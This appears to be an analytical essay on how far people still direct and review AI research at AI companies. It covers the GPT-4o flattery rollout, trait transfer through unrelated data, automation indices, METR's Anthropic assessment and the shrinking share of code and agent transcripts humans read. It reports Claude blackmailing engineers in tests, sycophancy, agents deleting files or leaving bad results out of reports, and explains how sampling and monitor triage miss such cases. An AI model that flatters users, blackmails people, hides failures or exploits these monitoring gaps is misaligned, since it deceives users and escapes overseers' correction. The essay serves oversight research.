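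In practice both documents mix rules with principles. Departures from a specific rule are easier to see, and Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. But a rule can fail to serve its own purpose, as the one about professional help shows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a model to respond to the policy writers' reasons, and a model with good judgement might do this better than one with a rulebook. It is difficult to find out whether a model's judgement is good, and providers now use graders for much of that work.

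### What a random check can miss

A grader's errors can be hard to find by checking a sample of its scores. Suppose a grader scores 100,000 answers to questions with false premises, and 100 of those answers are about vaccines. The grader applies the rule well except on vaccines, where it gives high scores to answers that accept the false premise. Staff check its work by reading 500 answers, chosen at random, along with their scores.

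Each answer has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that staff see none of the 100 is about 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. There is a 30% chance that they see exactly one, which they might dismiss as a one-off mistake, and only about a 9% chance that they see two or more.

Their sample would still give a good estimate of the grader's overall accuracy, because the bad scores make up only 0.1% of the total. But those scores are all the training the model gets on false premises about vaccines. The model could learn a default on that subject that everyone at the company would have rejected, while staff truthfully reported that the grader was 99.9% accurate.

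Reading more answers helps, but slowly. Staff would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the bad scores. Sorting the answers by subject first helps more. If they fell into 1,000 subjects of 100 answers each, staff could find the fault by reading one answer from each subject, provided that someone had made vaccines a separate subject and the reader recognised the fault. A model would probably do the sorting.

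### GPT-4o's flattery

People can also approve a bad default after extensive checking. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nobody at the company had intended this, and OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

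OpenAI's fuller account, a few days later, traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

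Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured flattery specifically. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person or committee responsible.

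The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

People decided to launch and kept the power to undo the decision, but they did not understand what they were approving. They had a warning and gave it less weight than the metrics. One could say, stretching Aghion and Tirole's term, that some of the "real authority" over the launch had passed to those metrics. But no AI agent had proposed the flattery, and part of the faulty signal came from people clicking on answers they liked. The case counts against the simple view that defaults go wrong because people have left the process.

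OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. This should give testers' doubts more weight, but somebody still has to have those doubts. Flattery is fairly easy to notice because a user can see it in a single conversation, but a slight bias in how a model describes one political party would be much harder to see and could last for years.

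### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even someone who read all the training data might miss a bias of that kind. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Researchers told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls had no such effect.

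In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which made it broadly malicious, and then had it produce lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model, before any of this training, and under 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

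The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. A mathematical result from Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If two models start with the same parameters and the first changes slightly, a small step of training the second to imitate the first will tend to move the second's parameters in the same direction, whatever the data is about. The second model may therefore pick up changes that aren't visible in the data.

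Providers often train new models on text that earlier ones have written, so the finding matters for the new models' defaults. A person could read every list of numbers and find nothing wrong, so more human review would not have helped. But the researchers planted strong traits on purpose and trained the second model only on the first one's output, so their results don't show how much this happens in ordinary training, where the data comes from many sources. Staff can test the model that writes the data for traits they don't want in its successor. Because the effect depends on the two models sharing an origin, they can also use an unrelated model to write the data. "Teaching Claude Why" took a precaution of this kind by avoiding Opus 4.

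### Graders and hired raters

Defenders of AI graders can reply that hired raters were never very reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reports that its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When a company relies on raters, the policy they apply depends partly on each rater's judgment and so varies from one to the next. An AI grader can apply the same written policy to every answer, and when staff change a rule, they can have every answer rescored by the next morning.

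Raters also had no right to set defaults. They mostly applied the company's instructions, so replacing them need not take decisions away from the people in charge. It may even give the people who write the rules more control. Carlsmith points out that without a constitution, different teams at a large company may shape different parts of a model's behaviour, whereas a single document makes people look at all of it together. The GPT-4o case also supports this view. Human ratings probably did some of the harm, and a grader that applied the Model Spec's rule against flattery might have prevented it if given enough weight.

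This reply is largely right about consistency, but consistent scoring can also make errors worse. Raters' mistakes partly cancel out, while a grader may repeat the same mistake until training turns it into a default. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing sample conversations to train on with the preference model, the grader Anthropic was using in its regular training, and this did even worse than their first attempt. They think that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated on what appropriate behaviour looked like in that setting, so it seems to have shared the fault they were trying to correct.

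They did find the problem, though, and a systematic error, once found, is easier to fix than a scattered one. A provider with good graders could well have more control over its defaults than it had with hired raters, but staff would have to use some of the time they save to check where a grader is most likely to be wrong, such as on rare subjects or on answers where graders built from different models disagree. If they took the grader's consistency as proof that it was applying the rule as intended, the grader's interpretation would shape the model's defaults even where it differed from what they meant when they wrote the policy.

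## Who chooses what research is done

People at Anthropic had to decide that Claude's blackmailing of engineers in tests was a problem worth their time before anyone there could train it to stop. Choices like this determine what a provider learns about its models and what its next model can do. A behaviour document gives little guidance on these choices because it does not cover what the company should build.

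At most companies, experienced people decide what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the usual progression. A new employee carries out a task someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later she gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method herself. The most senior staff decide which problems the team should work on. Favaro and Clark write that Claude was about halfway through this progression by mid-2026, because people still supplied the goal but no longer had to supply the method. They report that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

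Goals and methods are hard to separate in research, though, because the method often affects which question gets answered. A researcher might ask an agent why a model does badly on a history test. If the agent examines the training data, it may find very little about Africa, and the team will spend the next month collecting more. If it examines the test, it may find that many of the official answers are wrong, and the team will fix the test. The researcher set the goal in both cases, but unless she considered where else the agent could have looked, she had little say in what her team did that month.

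### The automation scale

Claims about how much research AI does are hard to compare without a common scale. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI proposed one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. O\*NET describes the work of computer scientists too broadly to be much use here, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the proposal, list more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rate each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The levels are often labelled AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

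| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
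| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

A company might want to know whether adding school textbooks to the training data would make a model better at maths. At AL3, a researcher decides to train three small models with different amounts of textbook material, and an agent writes the code and runs the training. One result looks odd, so she has the agent repeat that run, and she draws the conclusion herself. At AL4, she asks the agent to find out whether textbooks help, and it decides how many models to train and which maths tests to use. She objects to one of the tests and, at the end, approves the agent's recommendation. At AL5, the agent does all of this without her, and the textbooks go into the next training run although nobody has examined the result.

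In each version, somebody first had to think of the question about textbooks, and the level doesn't show who. An agent could do an AL5 task on a person's direct orders, and a team could work at AL3 on a question that an agent suggested and a busy manager approved with little scrutiny.

Some of the tasks on Epoch AI's list involve choosing, such as deciding whether to use a training recipe on a larger scale. Denain and colleagues divided the tasks that need "taste" more finely than the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI could do them. The ratings of those few tasks are much better evidence about direction-setting than an average over all sixty. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that AI systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research at all, which a list based on how people work now would miss.

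### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does, with levels that match Epoch AI's. The index is the source of the 26% that Claude "led" in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none of the research that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at "collaborates", where a person still makes the decisions.

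Any index of this kind depends on which tasks it includes and how it weights them. A research leader may need an hour to choose an experiment that takes forty hours of coding and analysis. If the index weights tasks by time, her choice makes up about 2% of the total. Such an index could show AI leading nearly all of the work while people still chose every experiment, and it would barely change if AI took over all of those choices.

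Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate another copy's contribution to a task, or miss a corridor conversation in which two researchers decided what to do. If this bias stayed the same from February to August, it would distort the level more than the trend. The trend could also be misleading, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a threshold. If a rater draws the line where Claude does 80% of a task, and Claude's share of a typical task rises from 75% to 85%, the proportion of tasks it "leads" could rise from almost none to nearly all. The growth from under 1% to 26% may therefore reflect a more gradual change in how people work.

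Surveying staff instead might not be better. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that included a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

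Pistillo and colleagues raised the problem that a company-wide average can conceal a line of research in which AI leads everything. In a company with 50 lines of research of equal size, an overall figure of 26% could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every line, or that it leads every task in 13 lines and none in the other 37. In the first case, people make most of the decisions in every line. In the second, people only make requests, supervise and approve in 13 lines, one of which might determine how the company trains its next model. Anthropic's finding that no measured part of its research is fully autonomous doesn't rule this out, because AI could lead a whole line of research at AL4 without any of it reaching AL5.

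### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has more directly tested one part of research judgement, choosing the next step. According to Favaro and Clark, the company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

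Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won about 66 of these 129 comparisons (51%). Claude Mythos Preview won about 83 (64%) in April 2026. The improvement is probably real, but with so few cases, either percentage could easily be off by eight points.

Anthropic chose moments where it knew the researcher could have done better, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers, and Favaro and Clark don't claim that it does. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

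Combining the two results gives a rough estimate. If Claude wins 64% of the time when a researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time when she isn't, detours would have to make up about 68% of her decisions for Claude to win half the time overall. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers go wrong that often. Claude could still be valuable as a second opinion if the researcher could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, but she would need this skill most when her own judgement was failing.

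Knowing the outcome makes detours easy for the judge to recognise, but it can also mislead the judge about whether a step was sensible, because a sensible step sometimes leads nowhere and an unwise one sometimes works by luck.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests the research and engineering judgement of 14 models with 502 questions, notes that many models change their answer when a question's two options swap places. The researchers therefore ask each question in both orders and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score about 50% if each question were asked once, but zero on this test, where random guessing would score about 25%. The same bias could affect Anthropic's judge, unless the company corrected for it. It could also affect a research leader who asks a model which of two projects deserves more computing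 power, since the answer may depend on which one she mentioned first.

Favaro and Clark say that day-to-day research is largely a series of next-step decisions. This seems right, and it is a good reason to take the improvement seriously, because enough small decisions can take a project in a direction nobody planned. But in all 129 cases a person had already decided that the problem was worth working on, so the test couldn't show whether Claude would have chosen to investigate the crashing run or to do something more useful.

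### Problems that people set

People also chose the problem in the clearest public examples of AI doing research. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude only has to find ways to reach the goal.

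Pistillo and colleagues saw an early sign of decisions moving away from people in a more open-ended project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor had scored 60 points and the strong model 80, the people would have reached a little under 65 and the agents a little over 79.

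The agents had advantages that the percentages don't show. They worked for a total of 800 hours, probably about ten times as long as the two people, and used roughly $18,000 of computing power. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Most importantly, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. A rubric is a strong form of direction because it determines which discoveries count. If the researchers had rewarded methods that were easy for people to understand, the agents might have run quite different experiments.

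OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set the company's research priorities. People also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security.

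This is hard to interpret without knowing what the interventions were. A researcher might have answered the agent's question about where to find a file, or she might have noticed that the agent was studying the wrong thing and made it start again. Each would count as one intervention, but only the second is much evidence of human direction.

Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, according to Favaro and Clark. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76% by May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Staff may be making fewer corrections because Claude's work has improved, as other tests suggest, but they may also be reading it less closely. The success rate would rise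 in either case because it depends on the absence of corrections.

Agents have done worse when people judged their finished research than when they had a score to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents failed even though people had already supplied the questions, which many researchers would consider the hardest part of research.

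### METR's access to Anthropic

All of Anthropic's figures so far are self-reported, and outsiders have had few ways to check them. METR had an unusual opportunity to do so in 2026, when it worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

thezvi quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.) METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back relevant information in a few cases.

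METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

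METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though this estimate is also very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, so without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times that rate. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

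Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

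The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* goes slightly further and says that human researchers remain in control. That may well be true, but METR studied how fast the research goes and how much of the speed comes from AI, not who controls it. An assistant that never acts alone can still suggest most of the experiments its user runs. METR's finding also rests partly on what staff reported, and people don't always remember whether an idea was theirs.

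In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Even if the estimate were right, research might be going only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on about 55% of the work would double the speed of the whole process if the rest stayed the same. The remaining 45% might include waiting for training runs to finish and deciding which ones to start.

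The acceleration may be smaller than it looks, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more research tasks, future progress could be faster than the past year's rate. The index is also a poor measure of whether models are getting better at choosing research problems, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

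Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only what access it had, that there were redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

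METR at least seems willing to contradict Anthropic. It said the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Its judgement is probably the best independent evidence available about research inside an AI company. But that evidence covers only one company, and the redactions removed many details that might have shown which decisions people still make.

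### Steering more and more work

Responding to an objection to their own essay, Favaro and Clark argue that how the rest of the work gets done matters even if people keep choosing the problems. They say that big new ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They also argue that AI would speed up research greatly even if it never developed good taste, because each researcher could steer far more work than before.

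This argument about speed is reasonable, but the same change could weaken human control. A researcher who used to spend 5% of her time choosing directions and now does nothing else could steer about 20 times as much work with the same care over each choice. But she will know much less about how each project is going, because she used to learn that by doing the research herself in the other 95% of her time. The overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model is in the same position, and accepts more and more of what her subordinates propose. An anonymous Anthropic employee quoted in the essay says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

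Favaro and Clark report that work with highly capable models has produced far more ideas and tools than Anthropic has the capacity to pursue. In one way this strengthens human direction, because a leader with a hundred proposals can be more selective than one with five. But she will probably need an AI agent to cut the hundred down to a shortlist, and she will never see most of the proposals it rejects.

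The companies expect the human share to shrink further. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Favaro and Clark expect that, if current trends hold, AI could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. They describe three possible futures. In the first, which they think is unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the research but people still set directions and judge results. They believe Anthropic is probably heading for this one. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify the work.

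Some observers expect the third future soon. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Todd extrapolated his forecast from Anthropic's own automation data. Even if he is right about mid-2027, people might still be choosing every problem then, because AI can lead all the tasks in a project that a person thought of.

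A rating of "leads" means that a person made a general request and approved the result, while Claude made most of the choices in between. The researcher in the textbook example made such a request and approved the result. If the idea of using textbooks was hers, she set the aim. But she may have taken it from a list that an agent wrote that morning, and her work would get the same rating. The rating also doesn't show whether she understood her options. The agent might have considered recorded lectures, dropped them after one poor result and left them out of its summary. She could have refused the recommendation, and it would be easy to leave the textbooks out of a later model. But whether she would have a reason to refuse depends on how closely she read the agent's work before approving it.

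## How much of the AI systems' work people still review

How closely a researcher reads an agent's work before approving it depends on how careful she is and how much there is to read. Agents at AI companies now produce far more than staff could read in full, and the companies now use other models for much of the checking.

### Why review becomes the slowest step

Amdahl's law, which explains why delegating pays better as less human work remains, has a simple formula:

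S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents take over, s is how many times faster they do it than people, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes.

If a project takes people 100 days and AI agents do 90 days' worth of the work at 20 times human speed, the agents finish their part in 4.5 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 14.5 days and is done 6.9 times as fast as before. People do only a tenth of the original work, but their part takes 69% of the project's time.

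If the company doubles the agents' speed, the project will go 8.2 times faster than it originally did. If it instead hands half of the remaining human work to the agents, the project will go about 10.3 times faster. While people keep their 10 days of work, the limit is 10 times, even with infinitely fast agents. A manager in a hurry would therefore want to hand over human work, some of which is checking what the agents did.

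In the formula, the human part is fixed, but review tends to grow with output. If checking the agents' work took people five extra days, the project would go only 5.1 times faster.

Anthropic says it has already run into this problem, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as its staff pushed more code around the organisation. The company's October 2026 report, *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, gives more detail. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two Anthropic economists wrote the report with an MIT professor and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, using internal data and 17 interviews with employees. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

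The report found that interactive Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast agents would make such a session only 1.25 times faster, while people who replied in half the time would make it about 1.7 times faster. But the person isn't necessarily reviewing work during that wait. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that agents pause for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, and the person they need may be in a meeting or asleep. The 80% figure therefore shows that people are slow compared with agents, but not that they review the work carefully.

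Other figures suggest that employees can't review everything carefully. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the report's estimate that reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, presumably per person. Someone who did nothing else for 40 hours a week could read about 9% of it. In finance and accounting the estimate is 43 hours, slightly more than a full-time week.

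The number of code commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose to about 5.1 times its December 2025 level by May 2026. An engineer who spent six hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes in December would need about 31 hours by May to review them with the same care, assuming the changes stayed the same size. Staff have responded partly by building systems to manage the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. That could mean people are supervising more, or that they are building tools so they can supervise less.

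### Who reads the code

At most software companies, a programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which a colleague reads, comments on if necessary and approves. This is one of the few times a second person looks at the work in detail. At an AI company, the change might affect how a grader scores answers or which training data a filter removes.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of those bugs. All of them had got past the company's earlier checks, so the analysis left out any bugs that human reviewers had caught and Claude might have missed. The result is therefore a good reason to have Claude review code alongside people, but a much weaker reason to have it replace them.

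Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, also warns that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" and may rely on a model's help for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. The warning doesn't establish how often this happens, but a person who approves a change to an evaluation without understanding it can't tell whether the evaluation still measures the right thing.

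The most detailed figures on what happens to review come from a company that doesn't train frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

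The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote their own comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

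Percentages show only part of the change, because the number of pull requests grew so much. The table gives approximate counts by applying the percentages to a hypothetical 100 pull requests from before the growth.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

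People at the firm did more reviewing than before and commented on more pull requests, but the number that no person looked at rose about ninefold. Approvals without comment nearly tripled. These are hard to interpret, because a reviewer may say nothing either because she read the code closely and found it sound or because she had too many others to review. Half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before the change, so the practice didn't begin with AI. But the median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while her silent approvals doubled, which suggests that she was short of time.

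Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review. The labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The problem was the amount of code, whether people or AI had written it. Late in the study, the company began letting AI tools approve some changes automatically.

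Less human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Anthropic's employment report made a similar comparison of AI-written and human-written code and found no significant difference in deletions, bug-related removals or reversals. These results are evidence that much of the lost review had been catching few problems. But He and colleagues warn that their measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversal rates also leave out faults that nobody has noticed. Users of a customer-support product will report many faults, but a mistake in a grader may go unnoticed because it may produce only a slightly different model.

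Public code from AI developers shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source projects, most of them from 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady from early 2024. For pull requests with traceable AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

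*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect a project to be more careful with newcomers. If review declines mainly for the heaviest users of agents, it could matter a great deal at a provider, where heavy use is normal. But open-source projects aren't a close match for a provider's internal code, and volunteers have never had to review everything.

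When people do review AI-written code, they seem to put in at least as much effort as they do for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and in which the people involved were often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code. Steering gives the agent real direction, but the person doing it may be as likely as the agent to overlook a problem with their original idea.

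### One transcript in a million

Providers also have people who read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, to look for harmful or forbidden actions. They read a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's published figures to estimate the fraction of its transcripts that people read. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People read about 50 a week. That is between one in two million and one in a million of all transcripts, and about one for every 2,000 flagged.

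This estimate combines numbers from an August risk report and a September post on the pace of AI development, even though the volume of agent work was growing quickly at the time. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Most importantly, it counts only dedicated safety review. A researcher who reads her own agent's work and tells it to start again isn't counted, though she may do this several times a day. The estimate therefore can't support the claim that people see only a millionth of what agents do at Anthropic.

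A transcript may also be quite short. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If they produced all of these transcripts, each covers about three to six minutes of an agent's work on average. Even so, if each took five minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 100,000 full-time staff. Reading all the flagged ones would take only about 200, or perhaps 1,200 if each took half an hour. Anthropic couldn't have people read every transcript, but it could have them read many more of the flagged ones if it thought this was worth the money.

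OpenAI's comparable figure is higher. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions went to people for review. IT Brief UK gives the underlying numbers. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. None triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

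On these figures, OpenAI's rate is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's. But 1,000 alerts in five months is about 46 a week, almost the same as the 50 that people read at Anthropic. The rates differ because the estimated number of transcripts is much larger at Anthropic. That may be partly because OpenAI published its figures in March, several months earlier, or because the companies divide agents' work into units of different sizes. If safety staff at both companies keep reading about 50 cases a week, the published rates will fall whenever agents do more work.

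Most of this reading happens after the event. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. Reviewers can then learn how agents behave and perhaps prevent a repetition, but they can't block an action an agent has already taken. People can sometimes react much faster. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the run.

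### What fifty transcripts can reveal

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flags each week are serious, and staff read 50 flags at random. Each flag they read has a 0.1% chance of being serious, so they have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of seeing at least one serious case that week. They would need about 14 weeks to have a 50% chance of seeing one, and about 1,400 would have occurred by then.

Models filter and summarise the flags before Anthropic's staff read a selection of what remains, so the staff aren't reading at random. If a model ranks the flags by seriousness and gets the order right, all 50 that people read will be serious, and they will learn far more than they would from a random sample.

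But the problems people find now depend on the filter. Suppose that 90 of the 100 serious flags concern agents deleting files without permission, which the model ranks near the top. The other 10 concern agents leaving bad results out of their reports, which the model classifies as ordinary editing and ranks near the bottom. Staff will read 50 cases of deleted files and conclude that deleted files are the company's main problem. Even if they read ten times as many flags, they might never come across an omitted result.

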